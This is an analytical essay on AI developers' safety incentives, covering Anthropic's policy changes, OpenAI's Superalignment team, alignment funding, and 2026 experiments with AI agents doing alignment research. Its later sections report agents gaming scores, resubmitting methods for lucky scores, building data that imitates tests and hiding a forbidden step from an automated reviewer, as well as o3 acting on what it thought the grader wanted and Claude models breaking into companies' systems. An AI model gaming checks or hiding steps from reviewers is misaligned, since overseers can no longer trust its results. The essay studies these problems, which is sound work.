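Anthropic was most open about competition in February 2026, when its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

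Pausing would stop a company from training a more dangerous model if it kept its promise, and it requires no new science. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of what rivals would do in the meantime, so incentives directly explain that change.

No change in Anthropic's incentives would let it protect its model weights from the most capable attackers by itself today. In explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND study that grades the protection of model weights. At the highest grade, SL5, a developer could stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND called that "currently not possible" and thought it would probably take help from the national security community. But Anthropic also turned the grade below, SL4, into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it doesn't cite a similar verdict on SL4. Cost and competition may explain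 more of the SL4 decision.

The May 2025 change, which left theft by insiders out of the ASL-3 standard, is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that dangerous use by the public was more likely to come from someone tricking a model past its safeguards than from an employee stealing it. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put it into effect.

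### Testing time and a filter that lapsed

In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Those techniques were well known and took little work to apply, so difficulty doesn't explain their absence. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. Giving testers six months was meant to improve their work, but it also let a model change for longer between full tests.

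The evidence against OpenAI is stronger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time some staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested the earlier model GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If so, a longer test would have found such abilities, and OpenAI gave up some safety to save time. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true of tests for known dangers, but automation is less likely to replace a person who spends weeks looking for unexpected ones.

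Even a patient developer would struggle to measure some dangers. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing biology isn't the same as making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but reports that the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. A slower race would help with the delay but not with the ambiguity.

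The clearest case of a known safety measure not working as intended is a lapse in Anthropic's filters. Anthropic had developed classifiers to meet ASL-3 and had promised to use them. These programs check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in this protection that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Competition doesn't obviously explain the gap, since the company gained little from it. It looks more like Microsoft's forgotten signing key, where nothing alerted the engineers to the problem. A company that had to pay for such lapses would presumably check for them more often.

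### A speed-up just short of the threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models cross it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Above the threshold, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important evidence. Some of its promises about when it would delay a model also apply only then. These obligations gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a figure below twice the earlier rate.

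Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

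METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The speed-up is hard to measure. METR's best estimate for October was also about two, but its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and different assumptions about the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This difficulty can explain why Anthropic didn't know whether it was above or below the threshold, but not why the public version sounded more certain than the private one, which already contained the more accurate sentence.

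That doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company gave METR more access than METR had expected and let it publish the criticism. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

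Readers still can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing this material would have been technically easy, so competition explains its absence. But both commercial and safety concerns favor removing it, since a rival that learned how to go faster would threaten Anthropic's business and might also make the race more dangerous. The race model also supports secrecy on safety grounds, because teams in it take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more to the company.

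### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic defends the 2026 policy mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The race model only partly supports the argument, because when one team leaves, the less crowded race lets the others be more careful. Suppose four of five teams have a safety level of 0.2, and the fifth is more careful, at 0.6, but still has an equal chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 72%. If the careful team leaves, the other four raise their safety to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, so the careful team should stay. But if its safety were only 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 78% with it in the race, and leaving would help. This defence therefore works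 only for a company that is much safer than its rivals, and the company is not a neutral judge of whether it meets that condition.

Developers can also say that they wrote their promises before anyone understood the risks. Anthropic had expected clear thresholds, and hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. Unclear thresholds are a good reason to rewrite a policy, but they don't by themselves require a weaker one. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in the unclear cases that had come up by then.

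A third defence is that safe products sell. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model cheating on programming tasks, but customers gain very little when a developer protects its model weights from a foreign government. Anthropic itself writes that some of its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Competition has sometimes raised standards as well. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its first one, and that some companies have since added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In the race model, competition can't raise standards, because a team never gains anything by being visibly careful.

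### Why unsolved problems make promises expensive

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise, which it could meet with reasonable effort, and dropped the promise that might have required it to stop until someone solved the SL5 security problem. It made both decisions within a year, under much the same leadership, so the difference in difficulty probably explains a good part of the difference in outcome. Difficulty can't explain all of it if competition also grew fiercer between the two decisions, as Anthropic says.

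Keeping a promise to pause costs a developer roughly the length of the pause multiplied by the cost of each month's delay. Suppose each month of delay costs $500 million because rivals pull ahead. If a missing safeguard takes three months to build, the pause costs $1.5 billion. If nobody knows how to build it and the work takes four years, the pause costs $24 billion, which few companies would pay voluntarily. Without close rivals, a month's delay might cost only $50 million, and the four-year pause would cost $2.4 billion. The promise therefore becomes easier to keep if safeguards become easier to build or if competition weakens.

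An agreement among all the leading developers would make each month of delay less damaging to any one of them, without any new science. Anthropic's research arm has argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*). In its current policy, the company makes two conditional promises in that direction. If it has a model above the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it promises to match them.

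Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. To be sure of its lead, it would need to know how fast its rivals' research is moving, and it redacted much of the same information about its own research.

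## Paying for alignment research: what money, talent and computing power can buy

A developer that paused for a missing safeguard would have to wait until researchers invented it. If more money would speed them up a lot, alignment research is slow mostly because funders aren't willing to pay more for it; otherwise, it is slow because the problem is hard. OpenAI made a promise in 2023 that could have provided some evidence about which explanation is right.

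### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to learn how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, who gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, test whether it was aligned, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would count the problem as solved only once their evidence had convinced other researchers.

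The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that executives had routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously, but Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

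OpenAI had also never said how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total after three years.

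The episode is good evidence about incentives, because the company prioritized other uses of its chips over a team it had called critical to its mission. It is almost no evidence about how hard alignment is, because the team never had the resources, so we can't tell whether they would have been enough.

### Money and people in 2026

The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on non-technical questions such as policy, up from 100. Not all of the technical staff work on alignment.

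Public money has grown, but not steadily. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), began in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government promised a second round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

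Several members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the fund, have left to start Resolution, a non-profit that opened in June 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the non-profit's research. A month after Resolution opened, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", Pirate Wires (2026) reports. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

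Experienced researchers are hard to find. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it admits that it may worsen a shortage of people able to found new organisations, because it is trying to recruit them too. If all 80 came from the 600 people already in the field, researchers would have better pay and more computing power, but their number would not grow.

The money could also disappear quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that several large donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies. A crash in those companies' value would then cut funding for alignment, although it might also slow the development of dangerous systems.

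### Diminishing returns

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles output, because some researchers repeat one another's work and newcomers take up the time of the experts who train them. In a simple model, output is proportional to S^k, where S is the number of researchers and k is between 0 and 1. The table shows how much output would grow from today's level for three values of k.

| Technical researchers | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
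|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (twice as many) | 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.07 times |
| 6,000 (ten times as many) | 10 times | 3.16 times | 1.26 times |
| 60,000 (a hundred times as many) | 100 times | 10 times | 1.58 times |

Nobody has measured k for alignment. If it is 0.5, finishing twenty years' work in five would take 16 times as many researchers, or 9,600 people. That is a lot for a charity but not for a large industry. If k is 0.1, it would take about a million times as many, so more money could not shorten the work to five years.

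Research can also become harder as people use up the easier ideas. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured this in other fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year.

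Chips kept improving anyway because manufacturers kept hiring researchers. They could measure progress by counting transistors, and customers paid for each new generation. Alignment is a younger field, so it may have more easy ideas left. But a company that pays for alignment research shares the benefit with everyone a disaster would have harmed, and it has no measure of progress that simple.

### Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Leike

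Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks more money would buy very little. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that a billion dollars would make the field produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere". In the formula, his view corresponds to a k close to zero, or even negative.

His reason was that nobody can reliably recognise good work. He argued that you can't pay accomplished people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment research. Many of them made their names in fields where it quickly becomes clear whether a result is right, and they may do worse in one where it doesn't. Neither they nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad. He saw slightly more hope in promising to pay large rewards for good work once it has been done. That resembles a bug bounty, but Google can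 check whether a reported flaw is real before it pays. Somebody would still have to judge the alignment work, though perhaps with some years' hindsight.

Yudkowsky wrote that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again. He names no experiment that would change his mind. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't, because a capable system could behave well in order to deceive its testers. He complains that no general method exists for putting a particular goal into a system or verifying that it is there, so such a method would presumably change his mind.

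Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is less pessimistic. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon landings, to solving P vs NP, a famous unsolved problem about computation. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, which he puts at the steam engine end of the scale. But he thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, and that today's fairly well-behaved models are little evidence against this.

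People can still read what today's models do and see whether it is wrong, but they may have no way to tell with a system smarter than they are. Developers have also done little training so far on tasks such as running a business for years, in which gaining money and influence is part of succeeding. Hubinger worries most about this kind of training. At the start of 2024, he put the chance that it would cause a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%.

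He once gave a 5% to 10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He now says 1% to 5%, because models have grown much larger without this happening. For the harder problems, he wants developers to experiment on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in a known way. He expects careful tests of this kind to provide the strongest evidence for a training method before anyone uses it on a system they can't check.

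Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is the most hopeful of the three. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) relies largely on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Early in 2025, he was worried enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo. The audit scores then improved greatly within six months, and fairly simple training data almost eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour. Because this evidence made him more hopeful, he ought to become less so if the scores get worse.

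Those audits have the same weakness that Højmark and colleagues found in tests of o3, whose behaviour depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Leike replies that Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise a test, and that such recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. After he published the essay, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, which shows that good audit scores can coexist with serious failures elsewhere.

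Leike agrees with Hubinger that nobody has solved alignment for systems whose actions people can't understand. But he thinks people can avoid solving it directly by building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could still check its work, because the model would be no smarter than they are. Hubinger also supports this plan, but he warns that the model would have to be aligned first, that people would still have to know which problems to give it, and that a race might leave it too little time.

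Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, comes closest to the incentive explanation. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

### Which questions have a check

Leike has long argued that judging work is easier than producing it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. If he is right, people can let AI systems produce large amounts of research and keep only the good part.

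By mid-2026 AI models had refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders count such results among the signs that automated alignment research may now be possible.

Mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because they can check every step. If the proof is detailed enough, a computer can check it for them, as with seL4. A wrong proof fails the check however convincing it looks, and when a computer does the checking, failed attempts use only computer time. Under those conditions, money and computing power can produce solutions to problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

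The check works because mathematicians agree on what the conjecture says. Researchers have no such agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. As the xv6 project showed for software, a proof can pass the checker even when people have specified the wrong thing. Still, some alignment questions have good checks.

| Question | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
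| Does a theorem about a training method follow from its assumptions? | A proof checker | Real AI systems may not satisfy the assumptions |
| Does new training make a model lie less in known situations? | Tests that the researchers keep hidden | The model may lie in other situations |
| Can a weak model train a stronger one to give right answers? | Questions with known answers | The method may fail where nobody knows the answers |
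| Will a system smarter than people behave well when they can't follow what it does? | None that is reliable | |

Resolution hopes to move more questions into the first row. Its founders write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments for judging which research is promising. They want proofs that certain training methods would become safe enough, given enough data and time. They concede that such proofs will rest on simplified assumptions, so even a correct one would leave doubts that experiments could reduce.

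### AI systems that do alignment research

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI systems problems from the middle rows of the table. Anthropic researchers took part in both, and Anthropic sells the models the experiments used.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had published a paper on the same problem in December 2023. A small model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model had to learn from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

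(larger model trained with weak labels − small model) / (larger model trained with correct labels − small model).

If the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the larger one gets 80% with correct labels and 75% with weak ones, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The two people's work would have cost $16,800 at eight hours a day and $150 an hour each. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they were free to invent new methods while the people were tuning known ones.

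The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, but another promising one failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect the gain was small because they applied the method badly and didn't try every variation.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On the programming questions, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. The researchers had worked hard to prevent such tricks, but for the main contest they trusted only one of their three sets of questions, the set about which chat answers people prefer.

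Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten faults to reduce, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. Each method's score combined three to five tests and was zero unless the method improved the results of every test. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

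The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved almost all the results of longer conversations with an AI auditor. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and between them they covered seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

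The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. In a separate, fairer comparison, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

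Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, which excludes any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

The experiments show that computing power can now replace much of the human labour in one kind of alignment research, which must raise what each dollar buys. They provide much less evidence about the hard problem in the last row, because the faults were familiar, the target models were small, and people had already built the tests.

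### Whether money can buy better checks

Funders may end up paying for work that only looks like progress. Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. A check that passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones will approve 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only one approved idea in 12 works. With ten times the budget for ideas, the same check approves 90 good ones and 990 bad ones. The field publishes ten times as much, but readers are no better at telling which results to use. Yudkowsky expected something close to this from a billion dollars of funding.

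Spending on the check has a very different effect. If the check passes only one bad idea in a thousand, about nine in ten of the ideas it passes will work. Adding a second check as good as the original would also help a lot if the two made their mistakes independently, since 45% of the ideas that passed both would work. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

Independent review may be hard to get when similar models do the research and review it. One reader made this objection to Leike's essay, pointing out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors through. Leike reports that Anthropic made little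 progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear answers, although much of its research on overseeing AI went into them. He thinks researchers could work around this by having models try many things and repeatedly replicate the interesting results. Replication would filter out results that were due to luck, but it would not catch a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

Still, some evidence suggests that money can buy better checks. Chen and colleagues found that improvements carried over to other situations when agents optimised several different tests, but not when they optimised only one. People had to build those tests, and money can pay for their time. Wen and colleagues now consider designing such tests the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

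Model organisms could extend this to faults that a model hides. One team would train some models to have a secret goal, and another team, not knowing which ones, would try to find them. If the second team's method caught all of 30 such models, it probably misses fewer than one in ten, since a method that missed 10% would have only a 4% chance of catching them all. If it caught all of 300, it probably misses fewer than about one in a hundred. A funder could pay for this test today.

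But the claim would apply only to secret goals like the ones the first team knew how to create. A system smarter than both teams might hide its goals in a way neither had thought of, and testing more models of the same kind would not reveal that. To learn whether a method works on such a system, researchers have to find out whether it keeps working as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. They can measure this only with models whose answers people can still check.
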